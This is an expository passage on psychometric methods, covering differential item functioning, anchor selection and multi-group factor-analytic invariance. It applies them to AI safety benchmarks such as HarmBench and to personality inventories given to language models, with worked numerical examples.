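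Chen and colleagues choose the explanation with the least total DIF. They first fit the item response model with an arbitrary item as a temporary anchor, then shift family B's trait by the constant c that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects. One of their examples has ten items with equal discriminations, of which eight have no DIF and two have an effect of 1. The sum is 2 at the true trait gap. Moving the gap by 1 would remove the DIF from those two items but put an effect of 1 on each of the other eight, for a sum of 8.

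With equal discriminations, this amounts to taking the median of the items' estimates of the gap, so it gives the right answer whenever more than half of the items are free of DIF. The median can also be correct when fewer are, for example when 40% of the items have no DIF, 30% have shifted in one direction and 30% in the other. DIF is therefore much more dangerous when most of it favors the same family.

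Unequal discriminations make the condition stricter, because an item with a=2 counts as much as two items with a=1. If the largest discrimination is ρ times the smallest, a share of DIF-free items above ρ/(1+ρ) is enough to guarantee the right answer, which is two-thirds when ρ=2. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each of eight safety benchmarks, which would raise the share needed for that guarantee to about 91%. The method may well succeed with a smaller share, since the formula covers the worst case, in which the items with DIF are the most discriminating.

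The main advantage of this approach is its valid p-values and confidence intervals. Chen and colleagues simulate many sets of estimates from the sampling distribution of the fitted model, choose c again for each set, and record how much the DIF effects vary. Unlike purification, this accounts for the uncertainty in c. However, the theory requires large groups, and the method still needs a reliable fit of the item response model to each family.

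### Comparing many families at once

Penalized methods estimate each item's DIF and choose the anchors at the same time. In the simplest version, the program minimizes

-ln L + λΣ|γ|

where L is the likelihood of the responses and γ is an item's DIF effect. The penalty λ makes every bit of DIF costly, so small effects shrink to exactly zero and those items become the anchors. Researchers usually fit the model with several values of λ and keep the one with the best BIC, a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters.

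With several families, the usual version compares each of them with a reference family, so the results depend on the choice of reference and the other families are never compared directly. Lyu and colleagues instead penalize the differences between every pair of groups, or 45 pairs per item for ten families. They also stop the penalty from growing once a difference exceeds a threshold, so that the program does not shrink large, real DIF toward zero.

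In one of their simulations, ten groups of 500 respondents answered ten items, four of which had DIF. The new method found 91% of the pairwise differences in location and wrongly flagged 6% of pairs with no difference. The same pairwise method with an ordinary penalty found 95% but wrongly flagged 28%. Differences in discrimination were much harder to detect, and the new method found only 35%.

Lyu and colleagues designed the method partly for small groups, whose estimates can draw on data from larger ones. But even in their unbalanced simulations, the smallest group had 250 respondents. The largest developer group in Fonseca Rivera's pool of 192 models is Alibaba's, with 36. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform on AI model families.

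Penalized methods are also built to attribute as much of a gap as possible to impact and treat only the remainder as DIF. If most scenarios in a safety suite make one developer's models look safer, the analysis will normally treat those models as truly safer and look for DIF in the scenarios that don't fit the pattern.

### Whether most items can be trusted

All of these methods need enough sound items that give consistent estimates of the gap. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable for educational tests, where experts review a small number of flagged items and then revise or remove them. They add that one typically has to assume most items are sound for this process to be workable. That is a good practical reason to make the assumption, but it isn't evidence that it's true. The assumption is even harder to justify for a new generated suite, whose scenarios have no record of earlier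 use and all come from one author.

Results from AI benchmarks suggest that DIF can be common. In Dhar and colleagues' comparison of languages, roughly half of the MMLU questions had significant DIF in Swahili, even with the anchors counted as free of DIF. Families of models answering in one language may differ much less. Some questions may also have become relatively harder and others relatively easier, which would distort the estimated gap less. But a researcher who finds DIF in half of a suite has reason to doubt the anchors as well as the flagged items.

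### When one total covers several traits

In the examples so far, we have assumed that a suite measures one trait. If it measures two, sound items can show DIF, as in the ratings of borderline personality disorder.

Suppose half of a refusal suite consists of dangerous requests and half of requests for copyrighted text. Each item has a=1 and b=0 for the trait it measures. Family A's models have trait levels of 0.5 for refusing dangerous requests and -0.5 for refusing copyright requests, and family B's levels are the reverse. Each family refuses 62% of one type and 38% of the other, so their totals are equal. A researcher who matches models on that total will find an odds ratio of 2.7 in favor of A on every dangerous request and an equal one in favor of B on every copyright request. Every item would show large DIF by the ETS thresholds, even though it would show none if the researcher matched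 models on the trait it measures.

Searching for better anchors does not solve this. Half of the items put family B one unit below family A, and the other half put it one unit above. Chen's sum of DIF effects is then the same for every trait gap between -1 and 1, so the method has no single best answer. If the suite had 60 dangerous requests and 40 copyright requests, the method would estimate a gap of -1 and flag the copyright items. Which trait counts as the real one would therefore depend on the mix of scenarios, which in a generated suite may reflect little more than how often the generator wrote each kind.

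One remedy is to measure the second trait. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) treats DIF as the effect of a nuisance trait and estimates that trait from process data, which record how people worked through a test. An AI model's transcript might provide similar data, such as tool errors or remarks about being tested. But the method weights these features so that knowing a person's group improves the fit as little as possible. With enough features, it could remove a group difference that is part of what the test is meant to measure.

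The simpler remedy is to match models separately within each type of item. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, by Stewart, Botter and colleagues, reports the largest published test of this on a safety benchmark.

### The HarmBench audit

Stewart and colleagues asked whether HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford researchers, measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of its datasets might measure this tendency, but almost every model passed almost every item on three of them. They therefore analyzed the fourth, HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67%, using 81 models and 398 of its 400 items. Two judge models had rated each response on a five-point scale, and a response passed only if both gave it a perfect score. A higher θ here means a stronger tendency to refuse.

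HarmBench has three types of item: 199 direct harmful requests (called standard), 99 contextual items that place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers repeatedly hid 20% of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and used log-loss to measure how well each predicted the hidden responses. Log-loss is the average of -ln(p), where p is the probability that the statistical model gave to the actual response. Lower values mean better predictions.

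The best one-dimensional model, which gave each item a minimum pass rate as well as a location and a discrimination, had a log-loss of 0.322. A model with a separate trait for each of the three item types reached 0.258, and its log-loss was lower on all five random splits of the data. The two models typically assigned the actual outcome a probability of about 72% and 77%, respectively. Splitting HarmBench by its seven subject areas instead gave 0.255, which is hardly better and requires more parameters.

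The ordinary two-parameter model with one trait did far worse, at 0.470, but this figure exaggerates the case against a single trait. The one-trait Rasch model, a special case of the two-parameter model, reached 0.330. The reported fit statistics imply that the two-parameter model was also worse on the responses it was fitted to, which suggests that the program did not find the best solution. The Rasch results still support several traits, since that model improved from 0.330 to 0.263 with three traits.

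Copyright requests differ most from the others. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.79, but the copyright trait correlates with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues argue convincingly that this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether a model memorized it. Without the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one on every split, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293). Most of the evidence for separate scores therefore seems to come from the copyright items.

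For the DIF analysis, the researchers compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, whose average pass rates were 87% and 89%. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated trait and tested each item with the Mantel-Haenszel procedure. They used two simulated cutoffs, one for each item on its own and a stricter one for all the items together. The last column of the table uses the stricter cutoff.

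| Models matched on | Items | Beyond the item's own cutoff | Expected by chance | Beyond the cutoff for all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score for all items | 398 | 94 | 20 | 13 |
| Score on direct requests | 199 | 27 | 10 | 0 |
| Score on contextual requests | 99 | 16 | 5 | 1 |
| Score on copyright requests | 100 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

When models were matched on a single score, 13 items exceeded the strict cutoff, compared with only one after matching within item type. Logistic regression gave a similar result, with the number of flags falling from 17 to 2. One would expect these drops if the two developers' models had different profiles across the three types. The types came from HarmBench, so the researchers did not choose them to make the DIF disappear.

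Some of the difference remains, however. Across the three types, 50 items exceeded their own cutoffs when chance would produce about 20, and the excess is concentrated in direct and contextual requests. Stewart and colleagues consider the remaining pattern too weak to support a claim of widespread DIF. They also warn that models from one developer are not independent test-takers, which may have inflated the number of flags under the single score. The same dependence could explain part of the excess within types. Some of the original 13 flags could also come from badly matched models, if the single score came from the poor two-parameter fit.

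The researchers' most important caution is that the number of flags may be lower because matching on the score for an item type can hide a real difference between developers. That score comes from the same items that they then test. Suppose Anthropic had trained its models against the particular phrasing of HarmBench's contextual requests. All 99 items would shift together, and matching on the contextual score would hide the shift. This is the original identification problem within a smaller set of items. In the extreme case, an item could never show DIF if researchers matched models on their result for that item alone.

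Matching within the seven subject areas left two items flagged, both about cybercrime. The regression flagged four cybercrime items and one on misinformation. These flags may reflect real differences in how the developers' models treat particular requests. Stewart and colleagues did not try purification with separate item parameters for each developer, because no one has established that it works on groups as small as 21 and 11 models.

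They also compared 48 closed models, available only through their developers' services, with 33 open-weight ones. The closed models passed 78% of the items and the open ones 51%, but no item exceeded the strict cutoff under any form of matching. A large gap without flagged items is consistent with impact, but also with a shift shared by most of the items. When two groups differ this much, few of their models may fall in the same band, which makes DIF harder to detect.

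### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied a wider range of safety tests. They collected responses from 192 models to eight benchmarks, with 5,067 usable items. The benchmarks cover refusal of harmful requests, over-refusal (declining harmless requests that look dangerous), truthfulness and harm in context. They estimated one trait per benchmark for each model, then looked for common factors behind the eight traits in the 134 models with complete scores.

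One factor explained 47% of the variance, two 69% and three 77%. They chose three, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Some of their statistical criteria favored two, so they treat only the existence of at least two factors as firmly established.

A single safety total could be a misleading matching score. OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests, and its trait has correlations between -0.67 and -0.77 with the traits from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusal. A model that refuses almost everything and one that refuses very little could therefore have the same total. If one developer's models were stricter than another's, matching on that total would produce DIF in opposite directions on the two kinds of benchmark. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score would fix this for refusal, but not for truthfulness, which is almost uncorrelated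 with refusal strictness (0.01).

The contextual harm factor needs more caution. It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two benchmarks that score responses by searching for particular strings of text. The factor could partly reflect this scoring method. If so, matching models on it would match them on how they word a refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of statistical patterns and "not necessarily validated constructs".

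Their treatment of HarmBench as a measure of one trait conflicts with the audit less than it first appears to. They used 296 of its items, including 196 direct requests, which is about what remains without the copyright prompts. For that remaining set, the audit found only a small advantage for a second trait.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared pairs of individual models, but did not compare developers as groups or test for DIF. Using a 40-item test, they could not distinguish the models in 41 of 8,911 pairs on any of the eight traits. In 17 of those 41 pairs, the models came from different developers. Across the 41 pairs, the two models' responses still received different scores on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total.

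That is not evidence of DIF. Under the logistic model, two models with the same trait level and a 90% chance of passing every item will disagree on 18% of items. Each model may also have stable quirks of its own. DIF between developers requires a pattern that many of one developer's models share, and 17 pairs are too few to establish one. The pool has enough models for a first attempt, with 36 from Alibaba, 19 from Mistral and 17 from OpenAI before exclusions. It has only six from Anthropic, too few to repeat the audit's comparison.

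## Testing whether the whole test keeps its structure

The methods described so far test one item at a time. Factor analysts first check whether the whole test measures the same traits in every model family before comparing the items' parameters. The HarmBench audit, which had three types of request, showed why this order matters.

### The factor model

For one item, the factor model is

y = τ + λη + ε

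Here y is the score on the item, such as Bloom's rating from 1 to 10, and η (eta) is the respondent's position on the trait, written θ in item response theory. The loading λ is how much the expected score rises with each unit of the trait. The intercept τ is the expected score at η=0. The residual ε covers everything else that affects the score, including chance, and averages zero.

The loading corresponds roughly to the discrimination a, and the intercept to the location b, except that a higher intercept means the item brings out the behavior more easily.

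In exploratory factor analysis, the program estimates every item's loading on every factor. In confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), the researcher decides beforehand which items belong to which factor and sets the other loadings to zero. In multi-group CFA, which goes back to Jöreskog, the researcher forces some parameters to be equal across families and checks how much worse the factor model then reproduces each family's item means, variances and covariances.

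For a family with average trait κ and trait variance ψ, a one-factor model implies

E(y) = τ + λκ

Cov(y₁, y₂) = λ₁λ₂ψ

The intercept appears only in the first equation. If family B scores 0.4 higher on an item at every trait level, the item's correlations with the other items stay the same, so a researcher who looks only at correlations or loadings will miss the difference.

### Four levels of invariance

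Each level in the table adds a requirement to the one above it.

| Level | What must be equal across families | What a researcher can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which factors | Whether the same traits organize the responses |
| Metric | Loadings | How much the trait varies, and how it relates to other measures |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average trait levels |
| Strict | Residual variances | The spread of observed scores, as well as their averages |

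The step from metric to scalar invariance matters most for ranking models. Suppose two families both have η=3, and an item has a loading of 0.8 in both. Its intercept is 0.5 in family A and 0.9 in family B, perhaps because B's models open with a compliment that the judge counts as flattery. The expected scores are 0.5 + 0.8×3 = 2.9 for family A and 0.9 + 0.8×3 = 3.3 for family B. A researcher who assumed equal intercepts would conclude from this item that family B's trait is 0.5 units higher (0.4/0.8), although the two families have the same trait level. The metric test would not detect the problem, because it only checks whether the loadings are equal.

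If the loadings differ, the size of the error depends on the trait level, which is the factor-analytic version of non-uniform DIF. With an intercept of 0.5 in both families but loadings of 0.8 and 0.5, the expected scores are 1.3 and 1.0 at η=1, and 2.9 and 2.0 at η=3.

Strict invariance affects Bloom's elicitation rate, which is the share of rollouts scored 7 or higher. Suppose two models have the same trait level and both average 5 on a scenario, but the residual standard deviation is 1 for the first model and 2 for the second. If scores are normally distributed, about 2% of the first model's rollouts reach 7, compared with 16% of the second's. Scalar invariance only makes the average responses of models with the same trait level equal, while Meredith's definition of measurement invariance requires their whole response distributions to match.

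### Comparing fit

Researchers fit the levels in order and check at each step whether the new restrictions make the fit clearly worse. One check is the rise in chi-square, which works like the likelihood-ratio test for a single item. It has the usual problem that large samples make trivial differences significant, while small samples hide serious ones. Researchers therefore also use two fit indices:

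CFI = 1 - (χ² - df) / (χ₀² - df₀)

RMSEA = √(G(χ² - df) / (df × N))

The subscript 0 marks a baseline model in which no items correlate, G is the number of groups, and N is the total number of respondents. The comparative fit index (CFI) is the share of the baseline's misfit that the factor model removes. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size. By the usual cutoffs, a model fits well if its CFI is at least 0.95 and its RMSEA is at most 0.06.

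Cheung and Rensvold proposed rejecting the stricter model at each step between levels if CFI drops by more than 0.01. Many researchers add that RMSEA should not rise by 0.015 or more. The table applies these rules to invented results for ten items that measure one trait, with 300 respondents in each of two families. The baseline model has a chi-square of 2,090 with 90 degrees of freedom.

| Level | χ² | df | CFI | RMSEA |
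|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 150 | 70 | 0.960 | 0.062 |
| Metric | 163 | 79 | 0.958 | 0.060 |
| Scalar | 212 | 88 | 0.938 | 0.069 |

Making the loadings equal barely worsens the fit. Making the intercepts equal lowers CFI by 0.020, twice the permitted drop, but raises RMSEA by only 0.009. Scalar invariance therefore fails by the CFI rule but passes by the RMSEA rule, and the researcher would have to look at which intercepts differ and by how much.

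Requiring ten intercepts to be equal across families adds only nine degrees of freedom, because the program must now also estimate family B's average trait. If the ten items have equal loadings, that average absorbs any shift common to all of them, so the scalar test can't detect it.

The cutoffs may also be unreliable. They come from simulations of particular factor models, mostly with samples as large as those in human studies. The same error can change CFI by different amounts depending on the number of items and the size of the loadings. CFI also summarizes the whole test, so in a long suite it may barely move when one scenario has a badly shifted intercept. And a small drop in CFI is weak evidence of invariance if the configural model fits poorly.

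### Ratings, exceptions and near-equality

A five-point rating takes only five values, but the factor model assumes a continuous variable. The usual solution is to assume a continuous tendency behind the rating, y* = λη + ε, with thresholds at which the rating moves up a step. Equal thresholds then replace equal intercepts. Suppose the loading is 1, the residual is standard normal and both families have η=0.5. If a rating of at least 4 requires y* to exceed 0.5 in family A but 1.0 in family B, then 50% of A's responses and 31% of B's reach that rating.

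In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) calls threshold invariance the usual standard for language models because their questionnaire answers are typically ordinal. A pass/fail item has a single threshold, and dividing it by the loading gives the item's location b. Researchers usually test such an item's threshold and loading together, because two possible outcomes give too little information to distinguish changes in them from a change in residual variance.

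Full scalar invariance is hard to achieve in a long test. Under partial invariance, the researcher lets a few intercepts or thresholds differ and holds the rest equal. If one item in ten has the 0.4 gap from the earlier example, the other nine can still put the two families on one scale. The researcher can then compare estimated traits, but not raw scores, because family B's average over the ten items is still 0.04 too high. With four such items, it would be 0.16 too high. The researcher also has to decide which items to free, which is the anchor problem again.

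Approximate invariance requires near-equality instead of exact equality. In the Bayesian version, the researcher sets a prior under which differences between families are probably small, for example with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. About 95% of the differences should then be within 0.2 of zero, and a gap of 0.4 would stand out given enough data. A related method, alignment, suits comparisons of many groups. It chooses the groups' trait averages and variances so that most items agree closely and only a few differ a lot, much as Chen and colleagues look for the explanation with the least total DIF. Both methods can give wrong results when most items have shifted in the same direction.

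### Language models on a human questionnaire

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to test whether a questionnaire has the same structure in people and language models. It first appeared online in 2023 with Dorner as lead author, so citations of "Dorner et al. 2023" refer to this study. It covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long since replaced.

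The questionnaires measure the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. They include reversed items, where agreeing lowers the trait score. The language models often agreed with both regular and reversed items, for example that they were extraverted and also that they were introverted.

In the factor model, a habit of agreeing raises the intercept of every ordinary item and lowers the intercept of every reversed item once it is reverse-scored. These effects can cancel out. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything gets 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that human averages on the Big Five ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample. A language model can therefore get a personality profile that looks human by giving the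 same answer to every question, so similar averages are very poor evidence of a shared trait.

To study the structure, the researchers needed answer sheets that varied, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly gave the same answer to an item every time, even at higher temperatures (which make word choice more random). So the researchers had each model play 100 fictional people, each described in a few short statements about things like diet, hobbies and job. In human data, answers to the second questionnaire, the BFI-2, separate fairly cleanly into five factors. GPT-3.5's answers showed no such pattern, and GPT-4's showed only fragments of one.

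The table gives the CFI when the language models could see their earlier answers. When they couldn't, the fit was the same or worse.

| Respondents | One factor per trait | Three facets per trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Humans | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

None of these values, including the human ones, reaches 0.95. The factor model fit people's BFI-2 answers acceptably only after the test's developers added a factor for the tendency to agree, and this version did not converge (reach a stable solution) for any of the language models.

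The comparison between GPT-4 and people is also less direct than the table makes it look. With one factor per trait, the model fits GPT-4's data about as well as human data. The human figure for all five traits together comes from a different questionnaire. The drop in CFI from 0.78 to 0.55 when each of GPT-4's traits is split into three facets is suspicious. If the facets can correlate, the one-factor model is a special case of the three-facet model, so adding facets should hardly lower the CFI. The analysis may have treated the facets as uncorrelated or failed to find the best solution.

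The reliability results were better. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently the items of a scale go together, was 0.94 for Llama 2, above the 0.7 usually considered acceptable. Its CFI for the same answers was 0.49, so the items were strongly correlated, but one trait per scale did not explain the pattern. A researcher who reported only alpha would have concluded that the questionnaire worked very well.

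Sühr and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire is not measurement invariant between people and these language models, but they never ran the multi-group test, because no language model's answers fitted well enough to make it worthwhile. Lin describes a collapsed factor structure as a strong sign that even configural invariance may fail, though not as a formal test of it, and that reading seems right here. Sühr and colleagues also treat each language model as a population of 100 characters, so their study tests how well one model imitates the differences between people. They left to future work whether a questionnaire works the same way in GPT models as in Llama models.

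### When there are too few models

Multi-group CFA typically requires at least a couple of hundred respondents per group. Model families are nowhere near that size. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons*, gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families, which is a very large pool but averages only five models per family. Researchers with small groups often fall back on comparing loadings, most commonly with Tucker's congruence coefficient:

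φ = Σλ_Aλ_B / √(Σλ_A² × Σλ_B²)

The sums run over the items, and λ_A and λ_B are an item's loadings on the same factor in the two groups. A φ of 1 means the loadings are proportional. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.85 to 0.94 show fair similarity, and values of 0.95 or more mean the factors are practically the same.

This rule is too easy to satisfy when all the loadings are positive. Suppose four items have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in family A, and 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in family B. The order of the items is reversed and the two sets of loadings have a correlation of -1, but φ is still 1.64/1.74 = 0.94. No reordering of family B's loadings would make φ lower.

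The remedy is to measure how high φ gets by chance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, did this for 37 AI models that answered Lithuanian workplace questionnaires. Each model answered as 100 real employees, using profiles that gave facts such as age, education and job. The researchers extracted three factors from each model's answers and matched them to the factors from 263 employees who filled in the same questionnaires. They then shuffled the item labels 500 times and recalculated φ each time to see how much agreement arises when the items don't correspond. A model counted as above chance if its real φ was higher than about 95% of the shuffled values.

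| Questionnaire | Mean φ | Mean φ after shuffling | Models above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Attitudes toward change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 35 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 35 |

(The totals leave out models for which the factor analysis found no valid solution.)

The work engagement questionnaire has the highest φ, yet ten of the 37 models have values within the range expected by chance. One of them, Nemotron 3 Super, has a φ of 0.856, which passes the usual threshold for fair similarity. The work performance questionnaire has a slightly lower φ but much stronger evidence of a shared structure, so ranking the two questionnaires by raw φ would put them in the wrong order.

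Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute the high chance level for work engagement to its 17 items and three factors. This can't be the whole explanation, because the performance questionnaire has 18 items and three subscales, and its chance level is half as high. A likelier cause is how distinct the factors are. In the employees' answers, one general factor explains 45% of the variance shared by the performance items, compared with more than 60% on the other questionnaires. When most items reflect the same general factor, their loadings are similar, so shuffling them changes little.

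Beating the shuffled values shows only that the items match better than random pairs would, which is a much weaker condition than equal loadings. On work performance, the average φ remains below 0.85 even though every valid solution beat chance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also used a ratio that compares the correlations between subscales with those within them. By the usual cutoff, 33% of the pairs of subscales were not distinct in people's answers, compared with an average of 67% in the AI models' answers. The researchers had also planned to use the change in CFI, but dropped it because the CFA did not converge reliably.

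Congruence also doesn't test whether intercepts are equal. A result in the same study suggests that intercepts may differ between developers' models. The researchers measured each model's tendency to agree with statements, whichever way the statements were scored. All six Claude models agreed less than the employees did, by an average of 0.31 human standard deviations, while all four GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 models agreed more, by an average of 0.62. Every model played the same 100 employees, so the employee profiles can't explain the gap. The performance questionnaire has no reversed items, so a habit of agreeing would raise scores on every subscale, and two developers' models could have perfectly congruent factors without having comparable averages.

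To estimate how high φ could realistically get in a comparison between families, the researcher randomly splits each family's models into two halves, estimates the loadings in each half, and calculates φ between them. This is repeated for many random splits. If φ between families is about as high as φ within a family, there is no sign that the structures differ. With 24 models per family, however, each half has only 12, so the loadings may be so noisy that even halves of the same family disagree.

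Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used the same idea for their overall similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines five other properties of the answers. They scored a held-out fifth of the employees against the rest and got only 0.83. An AI model that scored 0.81 is therefore close to what a small sample of real people achieves, even though its score is well below 1.

Another check is to pool all the families, fit one factor model, and then refit it with each family left out in turn. If the factors change when one family is missing, part of the structure depended on that family. Pooling can create a factor that exists in no single family. Suppose two items are unrelated within each of two equally large families, but family B scores one standard deviation higher on both. In the pooled data, the items correlate at 0.2 only because the families' average scores differ, and the correlation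 disappears when family B is left out. A stable result is weaker evidence than a change, because a factor can stay the same in every refit while the intercepts differ between families.

### When comparisons between models need invariance

Two papers first posted in 2025 extend the invariance requirement from comparisons with humans to comparisons between AI models. Sühr and colleagues argue in a position paper that researchers cannot assume invariance between models, using the knowledge benchmark MMLU as an example. It has 1,763 questions about law and 303 about chemistry, so a simple average gives law nearly six times the weight of chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on legal text raises its total score, but it would be absurd to say that its general intelligence has increased. In the factor model, the law questions now have higher intercepts for that model than for others with the same general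 ability.

They accept that a ranking by MMLU score correctly reports which models got more of these questions right, and that it can be useful for tracking progress. Invariance becomes necessary when someone treats the score as a measure of intelligence or another trait behind the answers.

Lin also ties the requirement to the type of claim. A study needs invariance if it interprets a difference in average scores as a difference in the trait, but not if it only describes a single model. For comparisons between humans and language models, Lin requires at least scalar invariance or, with ordinal scores, threshold invariance. Lin calls comparisons between models "equally demanding" when they concern the trait itself. By this standard, congruent factors are not enough to say that one developer's models are more sycophantic than another's, however high φ is.

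Lin is less consistent about versions of the same model. The main text treats comparisons between versions as a matter of reliability and stability, but a table note lists them among the cases that may require invariance. Following the note is safer when the claim is about a trait. If a developer says a new version is less sycophantic than the last, the suite has to measure sycophancy the same way in both. Training the new version on scenarios that resemble the suite could lower its scores without making it less sycophantic elsewhere.

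## Results from giving personality inventories to many models

Three studies from 2026 gave personality inventories to many AI models and compared the results. None set out to test invariance between model families, but their results bear on it. Zierahn and colleagues used 244 models to ask whether Big Five inventories suit language models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treated 56 models as a single group but measured a response habit that would violate scalar invariance if families differed in it. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, came closest to a test between families by refitting a factor analysis 17 times, each time without one developer's models. This checks whether the pooled factors depend on a single developer,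 but not whether any item works the same way in two families.

### Models that barely differ

Zierahn and colleagues first assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories, meaning whether the items make sense as descriptions of a language model. The original items, written for people, did not reach an acceptable level, but items adapted for language models could. When the researchers gave the best inventory to their 244 models, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. The rest must come from sources such as differences between traits or between repeated answers by the same model.

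A share of 3% means the standard deviation of the models' averages is about 17% of the overall standard deviation (√0.03 ≈ 0.17). If the overall standard deviation were one point on a five-point scale, models would typically differ from the average by about 0.17 points. In the earlier example of partial invariance, intercept gaps on four of ten items raised one family's average by 0.16 points. So a fairly ordinary failure of invariance could shift averages by as much as the differences the inventory is supposed to measure.

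So little variance also makes the loadings nearly impossible to compare. In the factor model, the covariance between two items shrinks in proportion to the trait variance ψ. Two items that each have a loading of 1 and a residual variance of 1 correlate at 0.5 across models if ψ is 1, but at only 0.03 if ψ is 0.03. Even with 244 independent models, the standard error of the smaller correlation is about 0.06. Asking each item many times would reduce the noise, but the families in this pool average only five models each. The estimates would be too rough to reveal a difference in loadings, so a test of equal loadings would nearly always pass, and passing would not be evidence of invariance.

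Intercepts are a partial exception. If all the models had the same trait level, an item on which two families differed more than on the others would show DIF without any matching. But there would be little reason to run the test, since researchers want invariance so that they can compare trait levels, and here the levels hardly differ.

Giving the models different characters to play doesn't fully restore the spread of their answers. When each model in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study played 100 employees, the standard deviation of its answers to an item was typically about half that of real employees (0.55 of the human value for work performance and 0.47 for work engagement).

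The differences that Zierahn and colleagues found seem to run mostly along one dimension. Four of the five traits collapsed into a single dimension, with correlations of at least 0.92. Two scores that correlate at 0.92 share 85% of their variance, so comparing models on both mostly measures the same difference twice. The researchers also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the results suggest that alignment training moves scores toward socially desirable traits. This might help explain the high correlations, because models with more of this training would score higher on every desirable trait.

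If all the model families shared this collapsed structure, an inventory could pass an invariance test. It would then measure something like desirable self-description in every family, and reporting the scores as conscientiousness or agreeableness would be a mistake.

### How a response habit can look like a trait

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones, including Claude and GPT-5.4 models. Each model answered the 300 items of the IPIP-NEO-300, a Big Five inventory, with each item in a separate conversation and random sampling switched off. The researchers compared the results with those of 20,993 people.

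Their method depends on reversed items. "I worry about things" is an ordinary item for neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one. They describe a response as

x = m + k(θ - m) + u + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, k is +1 for an ordinary item and -1 for a reversed one, and ε is noise. The trait θ is on the same scale as the answers. The response bias u is a tendency to choose high or low numbers regardless of the item's content.

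Suppose one model has θ=4 and u=0 on a scale from 1 to 5, and another has θ=3 and u=1. Both average 4 on the ordinary items, so an inventory without reversed items would give them the same score. On the reversed items the first averages 2 and the second 4. If F is a model's average on the ordinary items and R its average on the reversed items before reverse-scoring, the two parts are

θ = m + (F - R)/2

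u = (F + R)/2 - m

Across many models, the covariance of F and R equals the variance of the bias u minus the variance of the trait θ. The correlation is therefore negative when most of the differences between models come from the trait, and positive when most come from the bias. Across the five traits, the correlation ranged from -0.82 to -0.69 for people and from +0.61 to +0.81 for the language models.

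The share of the variance due to bias is (1+ρ)/2, where ρ is this correlation. For neuroticism, ρ was 0.68 for the models and -0.82 for people, which gives shares of 84% and 9%. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variance between models and 9–16% of the variance between people.

These figures explain why an inventory can look reliable without measuring a trait. After reverse-scoring, an ordinary item contains θ + u and a reversed item contains θ - u. If a share p of the items is reversed, the average covariance between two items in a long test is roughly

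Var(θ) + (1 - 2p)² Var(u)

The bias has its full effect when no items are reversed, making them look consistent, and cancels out when half are reversed. Meyer and colleagues checked this on 29 scales and tasks, five from the Big Five inventory and 24 about risk-taking. The correlation between the share of reversed items and the average correlation among items was -0.95 for language models and -0.41 for people. The models' Cronbach's alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96 on tests with few or no reversed items, but their consistency fell to about zero on balanced tests, with an alpha of -0.52 on one task.

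The 24 tests include behavioral tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries. In these, a "reversed item" is one where the risky option is A instead of B, so a model's preference for one position can affect its score. The same can happen in a generated suite. If the sycophantic answer is always option A, a model that prefers the first option will look consistently sycophantic.

#### What it does to an invariance test

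Suppose family B's average response bias is 0.3 points higher than family A's. On a balanced inventory, every item fails scalar invariance, but B's average score is still correct. On an inventory with only ordinary items, B's average score is 0.3 points too high, but an invariance test would probably not detect this because all the items shift equally.

So the number of items that fail is a poor guide to how misleading the total scores are. Meyer and colleagues did not compare average biases between model families, but these plausibly differ, since Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that Claude and GPT-5 models leaned in opposite directions on agreement.

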